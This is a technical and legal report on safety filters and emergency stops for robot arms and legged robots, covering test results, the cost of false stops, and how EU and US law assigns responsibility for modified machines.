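At 1 metre from the wall and 1 metre per second, h is 0.75 metres. If α is 2 per second, the robot may accelerate at up to 1 metre per second squared, so a proposed acceleration of 1.5 is reduced to 1. At half a metre from the wall and 1.2 metres per second, h is 0.14 metres, and the robot must brake at 1.53 metres per second squared or more, whatever the policy proposes. When h reaches zero, the robot must brake fully, so the required braking never exceeds what the brakes can deliver.

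The designer's choice of α determines how early the robot has to slow down. With α at 1 instead of 2, the robot in the first case would already have to brake gently.

### The price of a limit that outlasts modification

Suppose that owners may fit loads that reduce the robot's braking to as little as 1.2 metres per second squared. With the heaviest load, the speed limit half a metre from the wall is 1.10 metres per second. The manufacturer has three ways to set the limit.

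| Basis for the limit | Limit without a load (m/s) | Limit with the heaviest load (m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original braking | 1.41 | 1.41 | The loaded robot hits the wall at 0.89 m/s |
| Weakest permitted braking | 1.10 | 1.10 | The robot always stops in time |
| Braking recalculated for each load | 1.41 | 1.10 | The robot stops in time if the load figure is right |

A speed limit based on the weakest permitted braking remains valid under every permitted load, without anyone having to remember to adjust it. It also makes an unmodified robot about 22% slower at that distance, so a stretch driven at the limit takes 29% longer, even for an owner who never fits a heavy load.

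Recalculating the limit avoids this loss of speed and response, but a person or system has to supply the correct load. If an integrator leaves an old weight in the program, as can happen with Standard Bots' Thor arm, the original danger returns.

The manufacturer can also limit the loss of speed by restricting what owners may fit to the robot. The speed limit depends on the square root of the braking rate, so it falls by a smaller percentage than the braking rate does. A 40% drop in braking rate lowers the speed limit by 22%, and a 75% drop halves it. A manufacturer might therefore support moderate loads with one fixed limit and require a new calculation for anything heavier.

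### Tests on an arm and a humanoid

Muraccioli and colleagues tested their filter on two physical robots in July 2026. The first was a seven-joint Kinova Gen3 arm, running a policy that someone else had trained without safety limits. The arm moved back and forth between two points 20 centimetres apart. With the filter on, its path stayed within half a millimetre of its usual variation, so the filter did not measurably impair the arm's performance in normal use.

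They then replaced the starting pose used in training with the manufacturer's default, a change an integrator could easily make by accident. Without the filter, the policy drove a joint past its limit and the arm's built-in protection shut it down. With the filter, the joint stayed within its limit and the arm kept running. The arm already had a working safeguard, so here the filter mainly prevented an interruption.

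The second robot was a Unitree H1, a humanoid with 19 joints. Its developers had trained the walking policy to respect limits on joint position and torque (turning force). Muraccioli and colleagues compared the policy alone with two versions of the filter. One kept the torques as close as possible to those the policy proposed, and the other did the same for the accelerations.

| Violations per second on the physical H1 | Policy alone | Filter matching torque | Filter matching acceleration |
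|---|---|---|---|
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version of the filter cut violations by 92%, but almost all of the reduction was in torque violations. A much simpler program that clips excessive torque might have achieved most of that reduction, but the hardware test did not include one. Joint-speed violations hardly fell, and one version of the filter slightly increased them. Each run lasted only about a minute. The limits mostly protect the robot's own joints, so the figures don't measure danger to people.

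In a simulated stress test, Muraccioli and colleagues commanded the H1 to walk fast. The policy alone broke a joint limit or made two parts of the robot collide after a median of 2.6 seconds, and clipping the torque made no difference. With the filter, neither happened, and the robot walked for about 3 seconds before it fell over. A version that ignored the safety limits lasted about as long, so the filter did not shorten the walk.

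Caution reduced performance more in another set of simulations. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) simulated a 29-joint humanoid walking near areas that represented people. They compared a simple filter at four settings with one learned by a neural network, using 4,096 runs for each.

| Filter | Runs that stayed out of the protected area | Task score, compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|
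| None | 80.37% | 100% |
| Simple, most cautious | 99.95% | 86% |
| Simple, cautious | 99.95% | 90% |
| Simple, bold | 99.71% | 97% |
| Simple, boldest | 94.80% | 98% |
| Learned (FAITH) | 99.95% | 97% |

The bold setting reduced unsafe runs from about 800 without a filter to about 12 out of 4,096, and lowered the score by 3%. Reducing them from 12 to two lowered the simple filter's score by another 7 percentage points. The learned filter reached the same safety with a 3% loss, so part of the simple filter's loss came from its crude model of the robot.

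### When a buyer swaps the policy

In theory, a safety filter need not reduce long-run performance any further than the safety limits themselves do. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves this for an ideal filter that blocks every unsafe action and nothing else. The proof assumes that the developer trains the policy with the filter on and deploys the two together, which is no longer the case if a buyer installs a different policy.

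*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) comes closest to testing this. It reports simulations of a game in which one four-legged robot tries to cross a line and another tries to stop it. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers trained one policy with a safety filter and four without it, using other methods to discourage violations in those four. They then added the filter to the four without retraining them.

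| Training method | Wins without filter | Wins with filter | Safe games without filter | Safe games with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run ends at a violation | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Fixed penalty | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Adjustable penalty | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Budget for violations | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| Trained with the filter | – | 77.5% | – | 87.9% |

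Three of the four policies won less often with the filter, and the best of them lost about a third of its wins without becoming safer. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies kept proposing unsafe moves, so the filter kept interrupting them. The policy trained with the filter had learned to avoid moves the filter would block.

The loss doesn't always occur. In a symmetrical version of the game, in which both robots tried to score, the added filter made all four policies safer and changed their win rates by between −4.7 and +7.4 percentage points. But even the policy trained with the filter broke a safety rule in about one game in eight, and did so in three of 20 trials on a physical robot playing against a person.

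Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that training a new policy through an existing filter can recover most of the lost performance. In a simulated driving task, a policy trained together with its filter scored 19.2, while one not trained through the filter scored 9.0. When they froze a finished filter and trained a new policy through it, the policy scored 18.5 and no run broke the safety limit. In a simpler task, skipping this training lowered the score by only about 4%, so the size of the loss varies a lot. Each figure comes from three training runs.

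A manufacturer that sells a filtered robot should therefore give buyers a copy of the filter to use in training. Otherwise a buyer may install a new policy, watch the robot hesitate, and blame the filter. Removing it would then look like a repair, much as bypassing a gate switch does to a technician looking for a fault.

### What a filter needs to work

A filter's predictions depend on its model of the robot. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a simulation very close to the braking example, in which a vehicle scored more the closer it got to a boundary it must not cross. A filter with the correct braking limit kept every run safe. A simplified filter assumed that the vehicle could change speed instantly. It was almost always safe at its cautious setting but scored about 10% worse, and every run crossed the boundary at its bold setting.

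Manufacturers' own figures can be wrong too. Muraccioli and colleagues found that the mass in the official computer model of the H1 differed from the real robot's by more than 8 kilograms, over 10% of its weight. They improved the model by hand, though not perfectly. A program then estimated the remaining disturbance by comparing expected and actual movements, so that the filter could allow for it. If the estimate is off, the filter guarantees only that the robot stays close to the safe region rather than strictly inside it, within a margin that grows with the error.

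The filter also needs recent information. Gao and colleagues give an example of a robot model that takes 100 milliseconds to compute a batch of actions, then sends one action every 20 milliseconds. The first action uses an observation that is 100 milliseconds old, the second uses one that is 120 milliseconds old, and so on. If the braking robot reacts 140 milliseconds late, its speed limit half a metre from the wall falls from 1.41 to 1.16 metres per second. That delay lowers the limit almost as much as the heaviest load does.

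A filter can run faster than the policy it supervises. On the Kinova arm, the policy ran 100 times a second and the filter 1,000 times. But running a filter faster helps little if the sensors are slow. Zhang and colleagues' physical humanoid sent commands 50 times a second but received a new laser scan only ten times a second. At a walking speed of around a metre per second, it would travel about 10 centimetres between scans.

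Finally, the filter needs a safe fallback for when the robot's limits conflict and no command satisfies all of them. On rough simulated ground, this happened to the H1 in about 5% of cases with the filter that matched torque and 11% with the other. As fallbacks, Muraccioli and colleagues tried either damping the joints or returning to the original policy with its torque clipped. Neither significantly changed how long the robot stayed up, and neither carries the filter's mathematical guarantee.

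### Threehalves and a stop that needs no software

All of these conditions concern software and sensors, and a designer can avoid them by stopping the robot mechanically. Satyress, a two-person startup in California, plans to do this with Threehalves, a four-legged rescue and forestry robot with a human-like upper body. The robot would balance itself while an operator within sight steered it with a joystick. It is still a half-built prototype, according to Fox Weather's *Meet Threehalves*, and Satyress told The Debrief's *It's Obviously Quite Over the Top* that a commercial version is more than two years away. The evidence about its stops is therefore, so far, an untested design argument.

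Threehalves will carry tanks of compressed air in its chest and on its back. If the pressure drops, pins lock every joint. The operator can press a stop button on the robot's stomach, and a bystander could pierce one of the marked weak points with a knife or a bullet. A Satyress representative told The Debrief that no software or control system "can be guaranteed to never have any kind of control issue". Electronics For You also describes a raised-palm gesture that halts the robot electronically, with the air brake as a backup. The gesture presumably relies on the robot's cameras, so smoke could make it useless when the operator needs it.

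The lock should survive most of the modifications in this report's earlier cases. A loss of air would still lock the joints if an owner replaced the policy, rewrote the control program or installed a faulty update. Someone would have to alter the air system or the pins to remove the lock. But a new tool could make the lock inadequate. Satyress shows the robot holding a petrol chainsaw, and locking the arm would not by itself stop the engine or release the throttle.

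The same design makes accidental stops more likely. A falling branch or a burnt hose could release the air as effectively as a bullet. Heat damage is a realistic worry for rescue robots. eWeek's *Chinese Robot Dog Walks Out of 1,000°C Fire Test After 10 Minutes* reports that a different four-legged robot's rubber feet caught fire in an earlier trial. If Threehalves froze in a burning building or on a forest track, rescuers would lose its help, and the locked 240-pound (109-kilogram) machine might block their way. Satyress says crews can replace damaged parts in minutes, but someone would first have to reach the robot.

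The robot's horns are another mechanical restriction. According to Dezeen's *Satyress designs centaur-like robot to give workers “superpowers” for dangerous jobs*, they are too wide for a standard door, while The Debrief reports that they only slow the robot down in doorways unless the owner fits larger ones. Either way, the horns discourage indoor use, which Satyress does not intend. They would also hinder a rescue crew that needed the robot inside. An owner could probably unbolt them.

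### How many false stops one needed stop is worth

A more sensitive safety stop responds to more real dangers but also to more harmless events. Because real dangers are rare, false stops can easily outnumber necessary ones.

In an illustrative case, people approach a robot 10,000 times, and in ten of those approaches the robot would hit someone unless it stopped. At its standard setting, the robot's detector catches 99% of the dangerous approaches and wrongly reacts to 1% of the harmless ones. At a more cautious setting, it catches 99.9% and wrongly reacts to 5%.

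| Per 10,000 approaches | Standard setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Needed stops | 9.9 | 9.99 |
| False stops | about 100 | about 500 |
| False stops for each needed stop | 10 | 50 |

The cautious setting adds little protection, though this is hard to see from the averages. It prevents 0.09 more collisions per 10,000 approaches and causes 400 more false stops, or about 4,400 for each extra collision prevented. If each false stop lasts 30 seconds, the robot loses about 37 hours of work per collision prevented. Many factories should accept that loss to prevent a serious injury.

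The answer changes if the stop itself can hurt someone, and what happens during a false stop matters more than how many there are. Suppose one false stop in 1,000 causes an injury as serious as the collision, because the robot drops its load or falls on a person. The cautious setting would then cause more than four injuries for each one it prevented.

### When stopping is unsafe

A factory arm on a fixed base can usually lock its joints and stay where it is. A walking robot may be mid-stride, with its weight moving past its feet, and if its joints lock then, it tips over.

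If a moving robot's joints lock, it tips forward when its speed exceeds roughly x√(g/l), where l is the height of its centre of mass, x is how far its support extends ahead of that centre, and g is the acceleration of gravity. A humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up and 15 centimetres of foot ahead of it would tip at about 0.5 metres per second, a slow stroll. A four-legged robot with its centre of mass at the same height and half a metre of support ahead would stay upright at up to about 1.6 metres per second on level ground.

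This supports Satyress's choice of four legs. 80 Level's *This Robot Is Supposed to Be a Rescuer* quotes the company citing increased stability and "failsafes over a biped" if the robot loses motor control. Satyress also plans for Threehalves to stand still while it uses its tools, when a sudden lock would do the least harm. The robot could still fall if it locked on a steep slope or with a leg in the air.

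A robot has to be programmed or trained to stop from a run. *The 9 absolute weirdest robots on planet Earth right now* (Taylor, 2026) describes a humanoid that beat Usain Bolt's 100-metre record by two tenths of a second. Nobody had programmed it to stop, so it ran into a padded wall at full speed and fell.

Some robots can stop safely only by carrying out a manoeuvre that ends in a safe state. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) requires the vehicle to reach a "minimal risk condition" within a finite time and to obey its safety limits on the way there. A walking robot might take two more steps and crouch. A drone has to land, because cutting its motors in the air would make it fall.

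The robot also has to remain able to carry out such a fallback. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) warns that a badly planned fallback can create new hazards, and proposes adjusting the robot's normal operation so that a workable one always exists. This reduces performance somewhat even when nothing goes wrong. For example, a drone might have to take a longer route to stay near landing sites.

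Sometimes a robot cannot avoid every unsafe outcome. Zhang and colleagues pushed a simulated humanoid near a protected area, often too hard for it to recover its balance without stepping into that area. Their learned filter made the robot fall away from the area instead of trying to stay upright. The robot stayed out of the area in 85% of runs with this filter, 84.5% with the most cautious simple filter, and 22% with no filter. With the learned filter, its task score was about a third lower than with no filter. They also demonstrated the behaviour on a physical robot, with boxes in place of a person, but did not measure how often it worked. If people were standing on both sides, the robot could still fall onto one of them.

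### Ways to soften the trade-off

Slowing down gradually makes false alarms cheaper. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, blend the policy's command with a safe one:

command = (1 − λ) × proposed + λ × safe

The weight λ on the safe speed rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. If the policy proposes 1.4 metres per second and the safe speed is 0.6, the robot moves at 1.2 when λ is 0.25 and at 0.8 when λ is 0.75. In the example with 500 false stops, replacing each 30-second restart with a slowdown that loses 3 seconds would cut the lost time from over four hours to 25 minutes. Fenceless factory cells already use a simple form of this method, slowing the arm as a person comes closer.

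Blending the policy's command with the safe command works better for speed than for direction. If the policy would pass a post on the left and the safe command would pass it on the right, averaging them steers the robot into the post. A robot that blends commands therefore still needs a hard check as a last resort. Cao and colleagues' design allows for one, but they tested the design only in simulations and on a cart that balances a pole, not around people.

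Approving an exception in advance removes the delay when it is needed, as DJI's standing unlocks did for emergency services. For the braking robot, the manufacturer could test ten common loads and store a speed limit for each. The robot could confirm which load it is carrying from the force its motors need, and use the slow limit for any load it does not recognise. An unloaded robot could still move at the full 1.41 metres per second. Advance approval helps only in situations that someone foresaw, and it can remain in force after the conditions that justified it have changed, so each approval should expire and apply to only one configuration.

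An override lets an operator deal with situations the limits didn't anticipate. If a robot has stopped in a fire, its operator could order it to crawl out, and the robot would record who gave the order, when, and which limit it affected. The robot responds immediately, but the record can't prevent harm and deters misuse only if someone reads it. The override should also stay within the robot's physical limits. An operator might reasonably raise the wall limit from 1.10 to 1.41 metres per second after removing the load, but above that speed the robot couldn't stop in time.

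Manufacturers can also use logs to find limits that are too strict. If operators override the same stop 50 times and the recordings show no danger each time, the manufacturer has grounds to test a less sensitive setting. Operators who bypass a gate switch by leaving a spare tongue in it create no such record.

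## Who answers for a modified machine in law

A record of who changed a robot also helps establish who is responsible when it injures someone. Under EU law, anyone who substantially changes a machine takes over the manufacturer's duties and must assess the machine again. The United States has no such general rule for factory machines. Employers there must keep the workplace safe, and after an injury the courts decide whether the manufacturer is still liable for an altered machine.

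The main European law is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It replaces a 2006 directive that gave little guidance on modified machines. Under that directive, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*, manufacturers, integrators and national bodies had to judge for themselves which changes required a new assessment. The regulation covers factory robots and most civilian legged robots. It excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes, as well as motor vehicles, so openpilot falls under other rules.

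### When a modification is substantial

Under Article 3, a modification is substantial only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone makes it, physically or digitally, after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It requires more protection. This means either guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

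The condition about extra protection is the narrowest, and a change can make a machine more dangerous without meeting it. If a plain steel fence with no switch can deal with a new hazard, the safety control system doesn't need to change, so the modification is probably not substantial. The explanatory introduction to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 describes the condition more loosely, as a need for "new significant protective measures". It also excludes repair and maintenance from substantial modification if the machine remains in compliance.

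The condition depends on what protection the change requires, even if the owner doesn't add it. Otherwise an owner could avoid the manufacturer's duties by fitting a blade without a guard.

The integrator is usually the legal "manufacturer" of a robot cell, since the arm alone is only partly completed machinery. A factory that builds a cell for its own use also counts as its manufacturer. Whether a later change was "foreseen" therefore depends mainly on the integrator's risk assessment.

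### Three changes to one robot cell

Suppose an integrator builds a cell where a robot arm with a rounded gripper packs cartons and a laser scanner stops the arm when someone comes close. The integrator has assessed the cell for speeds up to 1 metre per second along a defined set of paths.

An owner who replaces a worn gripper with another of the same shape, weight and force is doing ordinary maintenance. The replacement creates no new hazard, so it is not a substantial modification.

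The owner then loads a program that moves the arm at 0.9 metres per second instead of 0.6. The integrator's assessment already covers that speed, so this change is not substantial either, as long as the arm keeps to the assessed paths. A program that swings the arm close to a post at the same speed could create a new hazard, because the arm might trap a worker's hand against it.

Finally, the owner replaces the gripper with a blade to open cartons. The integrator did not plan for a blade, which can cut people. If the blade needs a gate with a switch that stops the arm, someone has to connect that switch to the safety control system, and the modification is then substantial.

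| Change | Unforeseen | New hazard or greater risk | Added protection that alters the safety control system | Substantial? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical gripper | No | No | No | No |
| Faster program within the assessed limits | No | No | No | No |
| Blade that needs a gate with a safety switch | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blade that needs only a fixed fence | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not |
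| Heavier gripper that needs a larger scanner zone | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Uncertain |

The heavier gripper shows a weakness in the definition. As in the earlier example of a fenceless cell, the arm needs more distance to stop, so the owner has to enlarge the scanner's zone or slow the arm. Either change alters a safety setting without adding a guard or a device. Read literally, the definition therefore lets an owner make the cell considerably more dangerous without taking on the manufacturer's duties.

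The owner would still have duties as an employer. *Transformation of machinery* (2024), a guide from the Dutch industry association FME, separates the manufacturer's responsibility for supplying a safe machine from the employer's direct responsibility for employees' health and safety.

### What the modifier takes on

Under Article 18, whoever makes a substantial modification counts as the manufacturer of the affected machine. That person has to assess the risks, prepare technical documentation and keep it for ten years, and declare "on its sole responsibility" that the machine complies. The machine also needs a CE marking, which a manufacturer uses to indicate that a product meets EU requirements. If the change affects only one machine in a production line, the duties apply only to that machine.

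The law treats an owner who skips these steps as a manufacturer who has failed to assess a product. Member states set the penalties, which may include criminal penalties for serious infringements.

Private individuals who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. A hobbyist who puts a blade on a robot arm at home does not become its manufacturer, even though the blade is as dangerous as one in a factory. The exemption would not cover a hobbyist who modified robots for other people.

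Article 17 sets a stricter rule for dealers. An importer or distributor who changes a product in a way that "might" affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. A dealer who loads different control software onto a walking robot before selling it could take on those duties even if the robot needs no new guard.

The original manufacturer can also make a substantial modification. VDW (2026), the German machine tool builders' association, points out that Article 18 applies to anyone, whereas the equivalent article of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act leaves out the original manufacturer. The regulation's introduction calls for a risk assessment of the updates foreseen when the machine goes on the market. An update thought of three years later may therefore need a new assessment, even if the manufacturer planned it.

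BAuA's *Interpretation Paper "Substantial Modification to Machinery"*, official German guidance on the old directive, treats a substantially modified machine as a new one that must meet current requirements. If authorities keep this approach, a robot cell built in 2015 and substantially modified in 2028 will have to meet the requirements in force in 2028.

### Why a retrained model is hard to classify

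Retraining a robot's model is a digital change, so the definition can cover it. If a robot arm works behind a fence and a separate safety controller limits it, retraining changes how the arm moves but probably leaves the protection adequate. The answer is much less clear for a robot that works near people and relies partly on refusals it has learned.

A manufacturer that supplies training tools expects buyers to retrain the model, but it can't foresee every set of training data. It could make clearer which retraining it foresaw by listing the tasks, objects and training methods that its risk assessment covers.

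It is also hard to tell whether retraining has increased the risk if, as in the HazardArena experiments, nobody tested the model's refusals beforehand.

Even if a model is proven to have lost its refusals, a guard might not be required, because the owner might repair the model with more training, which adds no protective device. An external safety filter might count as one, since the regulation's list of safety components includes software that ensures safety functions.

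The regulation's design requirements may matter more here than the definition. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. The machine must prevent operators from changing settings or rules, including while it is learning, if the change could create a hazardous situation. If a model's refusals are a safety function, a robot that lets buyers retrain them freely seems to break this requirement. The manufacturer could avoid the problem by putting its safety functions in a separate controller.

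Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but they must involve an independent body when machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" ensures a safety function. It is debatable whether this covers a model that someone fine-tunes once and then leaves unchanged.

Official guidance does not settle these questions yet. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is drafting the European Commission's guide, reported "slow progress" on substantial modification and a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions in its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026*. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the chapters endorsed by 5 November 2026 include one on protecting software but none on substantial modification. Even when finished, the Commission's guide will not be legally binding.

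### Protecting and logging safety software

The regulation also requires new machines to protect the software and data that their safety depends on from accidental or deliberate corruption. They must be able to show at any time which software they need to operate safely, and must collect evidence of any change to their software or configuration, whether legitimate or not.

The machine must keep a log of interventions and of new versions of its safety software for five years after each upload. Unlike a checksum, the log can show when someone changed the software. However, it exists "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance when a national authority makes a reasoned request.

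A new standard, EN 50742, will supply the details. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that the standard had reached its final vote by October 2026. The manufacturer must explain how to open and interpret the logs. If the logs use a binary format, the documentation must let an outsider write a program that converts them into readable text. Where digital logging isn't reasonably possible, physical evidence such as a broken seal can replace it. The standard does not apply to machines installed before its publication, so most robots now in factories may never have such a log.

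### Article 25 of the AI Act

Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, another company becomes the "provider" of a high-risk AI system, with the original developer's duties, if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to AI in listed uses, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market before the rules apply to it is generally exempt unless a later modification significantly changes its design.

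The amendments also strengthened the part of Article 25 that would help a buyer who retrains a model. The original provider stops being the provider of that system, but must give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

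Most robots will not benefit, because the same amendments moved machinery to a list of products that are largely exempt from the AI Act. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. It must carry over articles on matters such as risk management, logging and incident reporting, but Article 25 is not among them. A company that substantially modifies a factory robot by retraining it will take on the manufacturer's duties under Article 18, apparently without a matching right to the original manufacturer's test results. Medical devices stay under the AI Act's main rules, so a company that retrained a high-risk model in a surgical robot could still rely on Article 25.

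### The Product Liability Directive

The Machinery Regulation and the AI Act concern compliance, while Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, governs compensation for injured people. It covers products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

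Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. The product's safety law, where there is one, defines what counts as substantial. For a robot cell, that law is the Machinery Regulation, whose definition leaves it unclear whether fitting a heavier gripper counts. If a change is not substantial, the injured person may have to sue the modifier under national negligence law instead.

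A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it supplied the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from something still within its control, such as a software update, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety.

| Cause of an injury | Who is likely to be liable |
|---|---|
| An integrator fits a blade, omits the interlocked gate it needs, and hands the cell back | The integrator, as modifier |
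| The manufacturer's update makes the arm move too fast | The manufacturer |
| The manufacturer could have corrected a dangerous software fault but sent no update | The manufacturer |
| The original brakes fail in a cell that someone has since fitted with a blade | The manufacturer; the modifier can escape liability by showing that the blade did not affect the brakes |

These rules would make it harder for a manufacturer to remove a limit the way DJI removed its geofence. DJI could not argue that a drone had the geofence when it left the factory, because DJI's update removed it. The injured person would still have to prove that a drone without a geofence is defective, which is doubtful when no law requires one. The rules would apply only to drones sold after the December date.

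The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which probably protects hobbyists who publish forks of openpilot. A company that sells a device with such software installed can still be liable for the device.

### Altered products in US law

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious injury. A separate federal rule requires guards on dangerous machines. An employer who fits a blade to a robot therefore has to guard the blade but doesn't have to declare the modified robot a new machine. Medical devices are an exception, because the FDA gives remanufacturers much the same duties as manufacturers.

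Injured employees usually receive workers' compensation and, in return, generally can't sue their employer. Many sue the machine's manufacturer instead, even when the employer altered the machine. The manufacturer can then argue that the alteration caused the injury.

New York's highest court accepted this defence in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). An employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine to pull strings of beads through it, and the machine crushed a worker's hand. The court held that the manufacturer was not responsible for an alteration that destroyed a key safety feature, even if the alteration was foreseeable. By this reasoning, a robot manufacturer would probably not be liable for a defective design if an employer used a spare tongue to bypass a gate switch.

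The same court later limited the defence. *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986) concerned a forklift with a removable overhead guard. The court let the claim proceed because the manufacturer might have deliberately designed the forklift for use without the guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a 17-year-old lost a hand in a meat grinder after someone had removed its guard. The court held that a manufacturer may still have a duty to warn about the danger of removing a guard, even when the removal defeats a design claim.

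The forklift case is probably the closer comparison for a robot arm with adjustable limits. An integrator who raises a speed limit is using a function the manufacturer provided, so the manufacturer can't easily call every new value an alteration. The manufacturer would have a stronger defence if the integrator had replaced the safety controller's software. State laws differ, and some hold manufacturers responsible for alterations they could have foreseen.

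### US restrictions on foreign drones and robots

Federal restrictions on foreign drones and robots address a different risk, that a foreign company or government could use a machine to spy or take control of it remotely. In December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put foreign-made drones and their critical components on its Covered List. New models on this list can't get the FCC authorisation that most electronic devices need for import or sale in the United States.

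On 28 July 2026, the FCC (2026) banned new foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices", including humanoids and four-legged robots. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* explains that the category covers machines that can move around, so it apparently excludes factory arms bolted to the floor.

The rule applies to robots from any foreign country, although Chinese manufacturers such as Unitree are the most obvious targets. Whether it covers a robot depends on where and how the company produces it, according to Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026). An American company that builds its robots abroad faces the same test. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* puts the threshold at 65% domestic content, rising to 75% in 2029. The US Department of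 War can also exempt particular robots.

Owners may keep using the robots they have, and shops may keep selling models that the FCC authorised before the restrictions. The restrictions do not apply to purchases by the federal government, and they do not stop someone from mounting a gun on a Unitree robot bought before July.

The FCC's fact sheet does not address whether robots already sold can still receive safety updates. Since it leaves existing robots in use, an update that only lowers a walking speed or corrects a stopping fault is presumably allowed. An update that changes the robot's radio is more doubtful, because the FCC requires new approval for some radio changes, and equipment on the Covered List may not qualify for it. The FCC could remove this doubt by explicitly allowing safety updates for every robot already sold.

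Blocking all updates would create its own safety problem, because the connection an attacker might use to take control of a robot is also the one its manufacturer uses to fix dangerous faults. European product liability law gives manufacturers a reason to keep supplying updates, while the US restrictions stem partly from distrust of that connection. A manufacturer selling the same robot in both markets may have to address both concerns, for example by letting owners check and approve each update before installing it.

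### Whether the law reveals an undeclared change

None of these laws requires a modified robot to alert an authority automatically. The Machinery Regulation comes closest with its software log, but an inspector has to suspect something and ask for the log.

Neither a checksum nor the log detects a purely physical change such as the blade, so people may discover it only when an inspector visits or the blade cuts someone.

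Evidence of a modification may be gone by the time someone is injured. If an integrator uploads a new version of the safety software in March 2027 and a worker is hurt in April 2032, the machine no longer has to keep its record of the upload, although the Product Liability Directive generally allows claims for ten years after a product goes on the market. Under the directive, courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the companies refuse. But it is unclear whether an injured person could obtain the log, because the Machinery Regulation limits its use to showing compliance to an authority.

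The rules give owners a reason not to declare a substantial modification. An owner who declares one has to pay for a new assessment and accept the manufacturer's duties, while one who decides that no new guard is necessary avoids both. The threat of fines and lawsuits deters this only if the owner expects someone to find out.

Authorities could make physical changes easier to find by requiring a photograph of the tool and the guards in each cell's documentation. An inspector could then compare the photograph with the cell in a few minutes and spot the blade, even if the software log was empty.
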